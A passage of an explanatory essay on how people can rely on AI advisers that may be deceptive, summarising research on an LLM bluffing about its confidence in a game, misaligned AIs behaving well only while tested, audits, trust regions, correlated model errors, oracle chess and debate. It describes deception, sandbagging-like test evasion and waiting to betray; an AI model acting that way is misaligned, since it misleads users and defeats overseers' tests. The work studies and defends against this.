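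Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not all report honestly in either round. Suppose the engineer believed that every agent was honest. She would take a report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and she would blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without hurting its reputation, so it would have a reason to bluff.

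Suppose the person delegating thinks an agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of being able, and that strategic agents bluff by always claiming high confidence. Two-thirds of high reports then come from easy tasks, so an agent that reports high confidence has a 62% chance of success. She should still delegate, but having the agent benefits her only slightly, 90% less than if she knew it was honest.

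Bayes' rule also gives her beliefs about the agent after the first round:

| What she sees | Chance that the agent is honest | Chance that it is able |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| High confidence, then success | 46% | 75% |
| High confidence, then failure | 13% | 36% |
| Low confidence, so she does the task herself | 100% | 20% |

When the agent succeeds, she thinks better of its ability and slightly worse of its honesty, because strategic agents claim high confidence more often than honest ones. If the agent admits that a task is too hard, it seems honest but less able. With these numbers, the agent loses her trust in the second round after one failure but keeps it if it admits low confidence.

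A strategic agent with a hard task must therefore choose between a fee now and a likely fee later. It bluffs every time if it gives the current round more than about 46% of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because the human would then go back to treating failures as bad luck, which would make bluffing safe again. If she starts out trusting the agent enough, its reputation will survive a failure, and a strategic agent will always bluff, however patient it is.

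An agent can also claim less confidence than it has, which prevents the engineer from seeing it fail. Arghal and colleagues show that this can be worthwhile only when she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, play the agent. They told it the rules, what the user believed about it, how much each round counted and its true chance of success. They asked for its first-round report about 4,000 times, across 100 combinations of user beliefs and round weights. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete.

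The model bluffed less than it profitably could have, doing so about 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should, in theory, always bluff. Its stated expectations explain why. It estimated the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68% on average, even when she was certain to, and it overestimated how much a failure would hurt its reputation. A model that predicted its users' responses more accurately might bluff more.

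In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its chance of answering real mathematics questions correctly. On the same questions, its average confidence rose from 82% outside the game to 86% inside it, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. Someone who had learned from ordinary use how much to trust the model's confidence would have trusted it too much in the game.

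Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose by relying on the model's reports in the first experiment. They compared her results with those she would get from an honest agent and from doing everything herself. If she took the reports at face value, she would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. Being suspicious would let her recover less than a third of that loss. Even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, she would still lose about 48% of the gains, because she could not tell which high reports were bluffs.

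These figures describe a model with an incentive to mislead, not one in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues told the model that it was "strategic", that its reports need not be true and that it should maximise its fees. Changing the wording of the game raised the rate of bluffing to as much as 86% and the user's loss to as much as 85%. They tested only one model and represented the user with a set of equations. Real people might trust the model more than the simulated user did, or might stop using it after one bad failure.

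### Whether AI advisers would wait

An adviser will wait for the right moment to lie only if it values future trust. Many chatbots start each conversation with no memory of the last one, and gpt-oss-120b considered the second round only because its instructions described that round. There is little reason to think a typical chatbot plans a betrayal months ahead.

That is only partly reassuring, because a deceptive adviser that can't plan may lie sooner, though it would be easier to catch. In the Confidence Game, an agent that cares less about the future bluffs at least as often as a patient one. A chatbot can also behave like a patient enemy without planning anything. If its operator tells it to promote the bank's own fund only to customers with more than $50,000, it will be accurate about everything else and build up a good record. Training that rewarded the chatbot for revenue could have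 a similar effect, and Arghal and colleagues note that nobody would have to intend this.

A bank's chatbot also differs from Sobel's enemy because it has thousands of customers, and any of them may discover a deception and warn the others. Suppose each misled customer has a 1% chance of finding out and telling the public. If the bank misleads 500 customers, exposure is almost certain, but if it misleads only 20, the chance of exposure is 18%. A shared reputation therefore protects people best against widespread deception, and a careful operator would mislead only the few customers with the most to lose. It could also mislead everyone in the same week, before any warning could spread.

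Random audits make waiting less profitable, because somebody may check the very answer that the enemy has been waiting to give. Suppose that an auditor checks a share a of answers before customers act on them, that a lie would earn the operator G, and that being caught would cost it future business worth F. If lies that escape the audit are never discovered, lying pays only when:

(1 − a) × G > a × F

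If the adviser would earn 300 dollars by lying about the woman's savings and her future business is worth 1,000, auditing 23% of answers is enough to make lying unprofitable. If she is about to close her account, her future business is worth nothing, and only auditing every answer would remove the incentive to lie.

Audits work much better when the auditor publishes the results. If one proven lie would cost the operator $100,000 in business from other customers, auditing about three answers in 1,000 is enough. A consumer organisation could do this by posing as customers. Some of them would have to appear to have large savings, because an adviser waiting to mislead would answer questions about small sums truthfully. The organisation would also have to ask about things it can verify, such as a fund's charges.

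## How far to follow an adviser that may be an adversary

Audits protect customers over time, but the woman choosing a fund has to decide this week, probably without knowing whether anyone has audited her chatbot. She needs a rule that limits her losses even if she never finds out whether the chatbot is on her side. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives the best such rule for someone who knows how likely her adviser is to be on her side, but not how it would behave if it weren't.

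### Guarding against the worst case

In their model, the adviser has some information about the state of the world, such as which fund is better, and the decision-maker may have some of her own. With probability α, the alignment probability, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may say anything. She chooses a rule, σ, for what to do after each possible report, and rates the rule by the payoff it guarantees:

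U(σ) = α × E[u | truthful adviser, σ] + (1 − α) × min over β of E[u | misaligned adviser using β, σ]

Here u measures how well the decision turns out for her, E is an average, and β is the misaligned adviser's strategy for choosing what to say. She adds her average result with a truthful adviser to her average result with one that knows her rule and says whatever hurts her most, weighting each by the probability of that kind of adviser.

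Dworczak and Smolin assume only that the decision-maker cannot rule out that a misaligned adviser is malicious, not that misaligned advisers usually are. If her α is right, her average result will be at least U(σ), whatever form the misalignment takes.

### Three decisions

The rule is easiest to see with an adviser that knows the right answer and a decision-maker who knows nothing beyond the odds.

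Suppose an investor must choose between two funds that are equally likely to be the better one. She scores +1 for choosing the better fund and −1 for choosing the other. With probability α, her adviser is truthful and names the better fund; otherwise, the adviser is hostile and names the worse one. Following the advice therefore gives her an expected score of α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. Tossing a coin gives an expected score of 0, so she should follow the advice only if α is more than 1/2.

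Now suppose there are N funds, and only one is suitable. Each is equally likely to be the suitable one, which is worth 1 to her, and the others are worth nothing. Her expected value is at least α, the chance that the adviser is aligned, if she follows its advice, and 1/N if she guesses. With ten funds, she should follow an adviser that has only an 11% chance of being aligned. A hostile adviser can make sure she misses the right fund, but she would miss it nine times in ten by guessing.

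In the third decision, she can accept or reject an investment that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 10. Rejecting it yields 0, which is the best she can do alone. With a truthful adviser she accepts only good investments and averages 0.5. With a hostile one she accepts only bad investments and averages −5. Following guarantees:

0.5α − 5(1 − α) = 5.5α − 5

This is positive only if α is more than 10/11, or about 91%.

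### Why one half is not always enough

Dworczak and Smolin prove that an alignment probability above 1/2 is always enough when even a slight change in the decision-maker's beliefs lets her choose a little better. With N possible states of the world, the exact threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows.

The third decision does not meet that condition. Suppose α is 75% and hostile advisers always recommend the bad investments. A recommendation to accept then raises the chance that the investment is good from 50% to 75%. But a loss would be ten times as large as a gain, so she should accept only if that chance is above 10/11, or about 91%. She should still reject the investment.

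The same advice could be useful if she also had evidence of her own. Suppose her research suggested the investment was 80% likely to be good. Without advice, she would still reject it. A recommendation from a chatbot that didn't know about her research would raise the chance to 92%, which would make accepting the better choice. Someone whose own evidence varies widely from case to case will sometimes be close enough to the threshold for advice to change the decision.

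For someone who must accept or reject and has no such evidence, Dworczak and Smolin give the threshold as:

α = max(L, G) / (L + G)

G is what she would gain on average by accepting only the good investments, and L is what she would lose by accepting only the bad ones. In the third decision, G is 0.5 and L is 5. The threshold is never below one half, and equals one half only when L and G are equal.

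The low threshold in the second decision also depends on the wrong funds being harmless. If one of the ten were a fraud that would cost her 10, and she could decline all of them, a hostile adviser would name the fraud every time and the threshold would again be 10/11. Having more possibilities does not always lower the threshold, either. Dworczak and Smolin describe a case in which every opinion the adviser might hold has an equal and opposite one. A hostile adviser can then cancel out an honest one by reporting the opposite of what it believes, so the threshold stays at one half however many possibilities there are.

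### The trust region

So far the adviser has only named an option. If it reports a probability instead, the decision-maker can follow it part of the way. Dworczak and Smolin prove that her best rule is always to take a report at face value if it falls within a certain set of beliefs, called the trust region. If the report falls outside this set, she acts on a belief on the boundary. Out of all the beliefs she trusts, this is the one whose best choice would serve her best if the report were true.

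The main example is a doctor deciding whether to send a patient for more tests. She has examined the patient, and an AI has analysed an X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is sick. Half of all patients are sick, a missed illness is as bad as an unnecessary test, and the AI and the doctor have independent evidence of equal quality. She should ignore the AI if α is 50% or less, and trust reports between 36% and 64% if α is 75%. The range widens to 24–76% when α is 90%, and to 8–92% when it is 99%.

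Suppose the doctor estimates a 20% chance of illness from her own examination and the AI reports 95%. If she took the report at face value, she would put the combined chance at 83% and order tests. If α is 75%, she treats the report as 64%, which lowers the combined chance to 31%, and she doesn't order them.

Treating a report of 95% this way is accurate if hostile AIs do their worst, even though it seems harsh. Out of 1,000 patients, honest AIs would report more than 64% for about 270, of whom 222 are sick. Hostile AIs would do the same for about 125 patients whose X-rays look healthy, of whom 31 are sick. In total, 253 of these 395 patients are sick, or 64%. Applying Bayes' rule to these reports gives the same boundary, so the doctor doesn't have to commit to that boundary in advance.

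The table compares three rules when α is 75%, showing how often the doctor makes the right decision.

| Doctor's rule | If the AI is honest | If the AI does its worst | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Use the trust region | 80% | 66% | 77% |
| Take every report at face value | 83% | 25% | 69% |

With the trust region, she loses 3 points if the AI is honest and saves 41 if it is hostile. However, using the trust region is less than 2 points better than ignoring the AI. An adviser with a one-in-four chance of being hostile helps her very little, even when she uses it as well as possible.

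The region need not be symmetrical. If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor believes more of the alarming reports and fewer of the reassuring ones.

### Extreme advice and irreversible choices

Extreme advice should therefore move a decision less than its stated confidence suggests. This limits the damage without requiring anyone to detect a lie. A hostile adviser gains nothing by expressing confidence beyond the boundary, and the guarantee already accounts for any harm from a moderate lie. The same applies to unusual advice. If the chatbot tells the woman to put all her savings into one small technology fund, she might act as if it had told her to hold somewhat more in shares than she had planned.

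Dworczak and Smolin recommend setting limits on how far to follow advice before seeing it. An organisation could let an AI decide within an approved range. If a recommendation fell outside that range, the organisation could either cut it back or send it for further tests, a second opinion or a person's approval.

A person usually needs less confidence in an adviser when the choice can be reversed. In the third decision, the woman needed to be 91% sure the adviser was honest because a bad investment would lose her 10. If she could cancel within a month and lose only 2, she would need to be 67% sure, and if she could limit the loss to 1, 50% sure. If she could lose 100, she would need to be 99% sure. Following a chatbot's advice is therefore safer when she can leave the fund without a penalty than when it locks her money up for five years.

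If a mistake would cost only 0.1, the threshold goes back up to 91%. She would accept such an investment without any advice, so a hostile adviser could only hurt her by talking her out of good ones. When one choice is clearly safer than the other, she needs an adviser least and should demand the most trustworthiness before letting one change her mind.

This caution is unnecessary when the adviser is certain to be honest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, based on an online experiment in which people used GPT-4o to help them judge whether statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide alone when it was confident and left the uncertain cases to people. Participants gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model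 from 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that involving people would add almost nothing.

Their AI had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, and they assume that its stated probabilities are accurate. α was therefore effectively 1, so the trust region covers every report. The two results differ because confident reports are the most useful kind from an honest adviser and the most harmful kind from a hostile one.

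### Where the alignment probability comes from

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given. The woman has no value for α, and a wrong guess could lose her a lot in decisions like the third. If she assumes α is 95% and follows the advice, she gains 0.23 on average if she is right, but loses 0.60 on average if α is really 80%.

People may also misjudge an AI adviser in a predictable direction. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people assumed that AI systems were like humans, and like themselves. Someone who assumes that a chatbot would choose as she would may delegate decisions to it that she ought to make herself.

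A deceptive adviser can build a good record by waiting to deceive, so a good record doesn't prove that an adviser is honest. Tests can be more informative, but only if the adviser can't recognise them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a user who tests an AI on copies of the real task before deciding whether to use it. If a misaligned AI knows when it is being tested, it behaves well until the tests are over, and the user learns nothing from them. If it can't tell a test from real use and remembers no earlier tests, it must either risk failing a test by misbehaving or behave well in real use too.

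Suppose that a misaligned AI gains 1 if it misleads the user in real use, loses 1 if it gives her good advice in real use, and gets 0 if she turns it down. She will use it only if it passes every test, and it cannot tell tests from real use. With one test, its best plan is to give good advice 25% of the time, which is also its chance of passing. With five tests, its best plan is to give good advice 42% of the time, and it passes all five about 1.3% of the time. If the user started with α, her probability that the AI is aligned, at 50%, she could raise it to 80% after one passed test and to 99% after five. If the AI could recognise the tests, it would pass them all, and α would stay at 50%.

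Chen and colleagues show that testing still works, given enough tests, even if the AI picks up some clues about whether it is being tested. Developers can erase an AI's memory by running fresh copies, and a user can partly do the same by opening a new conversation for each test. She would also have to make her test questions look like real ones. If she asks about a well-known fund's charges without mentioning any savings, her question may not look like one from a customer with money to invest.

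### Advisers that are biased but not hostile

A chatbot that earns commission is built to sell a fund, but not to ruin its customers. Worst-case reasoning may be too cautious for such an adviser, depending on which mistake the adviser's bias encourages.

In the first decision, a misaligned chatbot that promotes the same fund every time is right by luck half the time, so following it does no harm on average. Following the advice is therefore worthwhile at any α above zero, and a threshold of one half would be much too cautious. In the third decision, a misaligned chatbot that always recommends accepting costs her 4.5 on average, nearly as much as an enemy would, so the threshold falls only from 91% to 90%. A chatbot biased towards rejecting would cost her nothing, since she would have rejected the investment anyway.

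An investor who knows the direction of the bias also knows which advice to believe. If only honest chatbots recommend rejecting an investment, she can take that recommendation at face value.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that letting an agent decide any problem requires almost perfect alignment, but that an agent with different aims can be worth using for particular problems. In one example, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box, but half the time he overvalues every amount by 4, and the other half he undervalues every amount by 3. If Alice lets Bob decide, she averages 1.92. She would average 2.33 with an unbiased Bob, and −0.33 with a Bob who used his information against her. Alice does slightly better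 without the biased Bob, but if she assumed he was an adversary, she would greatly overestimate the harm of letting him decide.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that even an agent trying to do its worst can be useful if all its options are better than her best one. The woman could apply this by limiting the adviser's options before she asks. If she first picks five cheap index funds that would all suit her, its choice among them can't hurt her much.

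Readers who do not assume the worst also have reason to discount extreme claims. *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) models readers of news that two opposed interest groups may secretly have taken over. The readers know what each group wants and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The more informative a suspicious message would be if honest, the more heavily they discount it, because captured news also consists of messages that strongly favour one side. If a chatbot's only possible bias is towards selling, the same reasoning suggests limiting the weight given to its praise of a fund and taking its warnings at face value.

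### What the adviser knows about the decision-maker

The doctor's guarantee assumes that the AI has not seen her own evidence. Suppose the X-ray suggests a 60% chance of illness and her examination 30%, which together imply 39%. A hostile AI that has only the X-ray would calculate that the patient is probably sick and report that he is healthy, which is the better guess given both pieces of evidence. If it also had her notes, it would report that he is sick. The decision-maker in Dworczak and Smolin's model would therefore never tell the adviser what she knows.

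Following this literally would make most chatbots useless, since even an honest one needs some information about the user's circumstances. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study what to tell an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. In their model, a hospital decides what share of a group of patients to treat, and an AI chooses which ones. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if it helps and -1 if it doesn't. The hospital can also limit how much the AI's data reveal about who would benefit.

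If the data are unrestricted, anything that helps an aligned AI choose well also helps a misaligned one choose badly, so each gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst. Suppose that 4/9 of patients would benefit, that the hospital treats 4/9 of them, and that it gives the worst case 5/8 of the weight. The best case is a gain of 4/9 per patient and the worst is a loss of 4/9, so the weighted result is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody.

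The hospital can do better by giving the AI data that identify patients who are certain to benefit, while withholding data that would let it pick out any patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. If the hospital then treats one patient in six, the best case is a gain of 1/6 and the worst is a loss of 1/18. The weighted result is 1/36, the best the hospital can achieve. In groups where treatment usually helps, the hospital should instead limit how well the AI can pick out patients who are likely to benefit.

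Fudenberg and Liang also find that a hospital should rely on the AI first for groups in which treatment helps about half the patients, and last for groups where the decision is nearly clear without it. This fits the accept-or-reject threshold, which is lowest when possible gains and losses are balanced.

The woman can't control a chatbot's data so precisely, but she could ask for each fund's charges and withdrawal terms without saying how much she has or when she will need it, then apply the answers to her own circumstances. She would lose any good advice that depended on knowing her situation, but a hostile chatbot would find it harder to work out which false answer would hurt her most.

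### Repeated decisions

Dworczak and Smolin's model covers a single decision. If the woman faced the third decision 20 times, and learned after each one whether the advice had been true, she could follow the adviser until its first lie and then ignore it. A truthful adviser would earn her 10 on average over the 20 decisions. A hostile one could cost her at most 10, because she would stop after one bad investment. Following the adviser would then be worthwhile if α were above one half, instead of the 91% she needs for a single decision.

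Trial and error works only if the user learns the truth quickly and can survive the first lie. Herrmann and colleagues note that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Asking again without feedback doesn't help much either, because a hostile chatbot is still hostile the second time. A series of customer reviews is different because each comes from a different person. Glazer, Herrera and Perry show in *Fake Reviews* that when any review may be genuine or fake, readers still learn something useful in every period, though more slowly than if all were genuine.

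The 20 decisions must also matter about equally. If one of them involves her life savings, a hostile adviser can wait for it, as in Sobel's model. For that decision, she would again need to be 91% sure that the adviser was on her side.

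## Choosing between advisers that disagree

So far the woman choosing a fund has had only one adviser. If she asks a second chatbot, it may recommend the other fund. One of the two must have given her worse advice, but she knows too little about funds to tell which.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably believe one expert over another. He was responding to John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose. The novice can try to settle the question herself, which is unpromising because the experts know so much more, or try to judge which expert is more reliable. Goldman took the second approach.

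### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their past record. All five are less useful when the experts are AI systems, but to different degrees.

Goldman calls a step in an expert's argument esoteric if a novice can't check it and exoteric if she can. Most steps are esoteric. Even when she can't follow those, she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater knowledge. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Such replies are no evidence of greater knowledge when they come from a chatbot, so the woman has to look for something in the reply that she can check.

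Credentials depend on the judgement of other experts. A chatbot's nearest equivalents are its test scores, which measure its ability much better than its aims. AI systems do much of the grading for these tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it makes the same mistakes.

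Evidence about interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This kind of evidence works almost as well for AI advisers. If one chatbot's operator earns a commission on the fund it recommends and the other chatbot's operator sells nothing, the woman has a good reason to follow the second chatbot. But she may find no such difference. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers cases where every expert may have interests that conflict with the novice's, and suspects that these cases are the usual ones.

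Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Novices can use it because a claim that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An AI adviser's record is good evidence of its ability but weaker evidence of its honesty, since a deceptive adviser can tell the truth until it has more to gain from lying.

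### Why three agreeing advisers may count as one

The woman could also ask more chatbots and follow the majority. Goldman warns against this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own word.

He proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose advisers X and Y both say that the first fund is cheaper. Their agreement multiplies the odds that it is cheaper by:

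[P(X says so | true) / P(X says so | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)]

The second bracket is what Y's agreement adds. It counts as evidence for X's answer only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the bracket are 1, so it equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The bracket also equals 1 if Y copies X 80% of the time whether or not X is right.

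Suppose a woman starts with even odds that a fund is a good choice, and three chatbots, each right 80% of the time, recommend it. If their errors are independent, each recommendation multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three took their figures from the same web page, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, the same as if she had asked only one. If all three belong to companies that earn commission on the fund, their agreement may not be evidence that it is a good choice.

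Real language models fall between these cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

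Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k advisers whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 90.9% of those, whereas unanimous answers from nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, but many of the questions had divided those people,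 so some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings.

Choosing chatbots from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two models will both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If both are 10%, two independent models would both accept 1% of false claims. Using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. With those correlations, the two models would both accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. In the study, pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from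 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second adviser's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The woman could ask two chatbots whether the first fund is cheaper than the second and then, in new conversations, whether the second is cheaper than the first. If both chatbots say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. This method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the dataset and models. It cannot expose two chatbots that consistently name the wrong fund, as competent deceivers would.

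### What a split vote means

Honest advisers often disagree, so disagreement is not a sign that one of them is deceptive. Three honest, independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48% of questions with two possible answers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that disagreements become more common as a panel grows, even while its majority becomes more reliable. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent on 61% of questions.

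When advisers are equally accurate and independent, the strength of their combined evidence depends only on the margin of the vote. A two-to-one vote is exactly as strong as one adviser's opinion, because the dissenter cancels out one of the others. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence, but people can't tell from the vote alone whether the panel is right.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. They were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% for incomes). Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

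People usually followed unanimous panels, even when the panels were wrong. On the income task, when all three AIs contradicted participants, the participants adopted the AIs' answer 90% of the time if it was right and 79% if it was wrong. When one AI dissented, participants followed the majority 46% of the time if it was right and 40% if it was wrong. The dissenter made people more cautious but hardly better at telling good advice from bad. A deceptive operator who controlled all three advisers could therefore mislead more people by having them agree.

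### Judging advice and producing it

If the woman can't tell which adviser to believe, she might concentrate on the advice instead. Many people hope that weaker judges can safely use stronger advisers, because judging a solution is easier than finding one. The argument has four premises:

1. Strong advisers can find good options that the person would not find herself.
2. At least one of the options they put to her is good.
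3. She is better at comparing options than at finding them.
4. The options that look best to her usually are good, even when a deceptive adviser has chosen some of them.

If all four conditions hold, she will do better by picking the option that looks best than by working alone, and she doesn't need to find out which advisers are honest.

The first premise is the reason for having advisers. The second holds if one of them is honest and able, or if a deceptive one is still building trust. Whether the third holds depends on the task. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Finding the cheapest of 2,000 funds would take the woman weeks, but she can compare the charges of two in an evening. Judging advice about which fund will grow faster over 20 years is as hard for her as making the prediction herself.

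The fourth premise is the most doubtful because a deceptive adviser can look for options that will fool her. Suppose she recognises nine bad funds in ten. If an honest adviser recommends a bad fund by mistake, she will probably notice. But a deceptive adviser that knows her weaknesses and has 100 bad funds to choose from can recommend one of the ten she would miss. She is therefore less protected against such an adviser than her skill at judging ordinary options suggests.

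### The chess oracle proposal

Chess is a convenient way to test this argument, since programs far stronger than any human already exist and each game has a clear result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed building two kinds of chess adviser, called oracles. A friendly oracle gives advice meant to help the player win, and an "anti-aligned" one gives advice meant to make her lose. The player gets one at random and knows the odds of getting each kind, but not which she has. The chance of getting an anti-aligned oracle is high enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

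They suggested training both oracles with the method behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. A third AI, the player, would learn to use the oracles' advice, and a fourth would be its opponent. Researchers could then find out how probable it must be that an oracle is friendly before the player should listen to it, and how that threshold changes if the oracle can explain its moves or becomes much stronger than the player. They could also have the player choose a move before hearing the advice, to see whether the advice had any effect.

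Miller and colleagues expect both oracles to need to understand people as well as chess. The hostile one has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. The friendly one may have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player can understand, because the best move sometimes looks absurd to a human, and the player would expect absurd suggestions from the hostile oracle.

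A friendly oracle may also try to prove itself by doing something a hostile one never would. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a player who opens two of many doors, one at a time, with advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle directs her to the great prize first. A hostile one would never do so just to be believed about the small prize, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the next suggestion. Now suppose that another door hides a trap, which works only if she opens it second and harms her much more than the great prize helps her. A hostile oracle would gladly give her the great prize to get her into the trap, so finding the prize no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. Good advice is evidence of friendliness only if a hostile oracle would lose more by giving it than it could gain from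 being trusted.

In a proposed variant, the friendly and hostile oracles debate in front of the player, who doesn't know which is which.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version of this problem in chess, using human advisers. In each game, one player faced a computer with advice from three stronger players, one of whom was honest and two of whom were trying to make him lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game and was written by its organiser, who was also the honest adviser.

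The player, Alex, won. He focused on judging moves rather than advisers, and played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended. He said the advisers suggested many moves he recognised as good but would not have thought of, and that judging whether a move improved his position was much easier than finding the best move. This fits the third premise well.

Alex was much less successful at judging the advisers. When asked afterwards who had been honest, he gave one of the liars a 70% chance. That liar had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him late. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that the liar also thought was best, but the liar talked Alex out of it by making up a threat to trap the queen. A chess program later showed that the threat was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. It also made him trust the liar more. Later the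 honest adviser recommended a strong pawn move, but everyone distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice.

In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were much stronger. He lost. His decisive mistake was capturing a rook on the advice of one of the liars. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook, losing his queen on the next move. He said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who suggested the capture was lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once the organiser told him, he identified the other with 90% confidence.

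The two results show that a player can win without knowing whom to trust and can lose despite recognising a liar, but not how often either happens. Nobody knows whether Alex would have won without advice, especially as his opponent gave away material for no reason. The liar he trusted never got the chance to do much damage. The second game had a different player, advisers and opponent, so its result can't be attributed to the larger gap in skill alone. Max was also confused about how players write down moves. Some readers thought this spoiled the test, while others replied that people who take advice from much stronger AI systems will also be short of time and confused about basics.

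### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally able AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. In the chess games, by contrast, the honest adviser competed with two liars, who decided when to lie. Debaters also see and answer each other's arguments, unlike the suspects in the RogueAI game. The researchers hoped that, with a capable opponent looking for mistakes, lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

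Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that the experimenter has assigned. The assigned answer is right half the time, and nobody argues against it. Comparing the two methods shows whether hearing the other side helps the judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific sources. The judges gave a first answer, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

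| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both people who accepted the consensus and sceptics by about 7 points. Consultancy hurt those who accepted the consensus and somewhat helped the sceptics, which explains the difference between the groups. When a consultant argued against a right answer, those who accepted the consensus gave it up 60% of the time and the sceptics 39%. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy could be due to chance.

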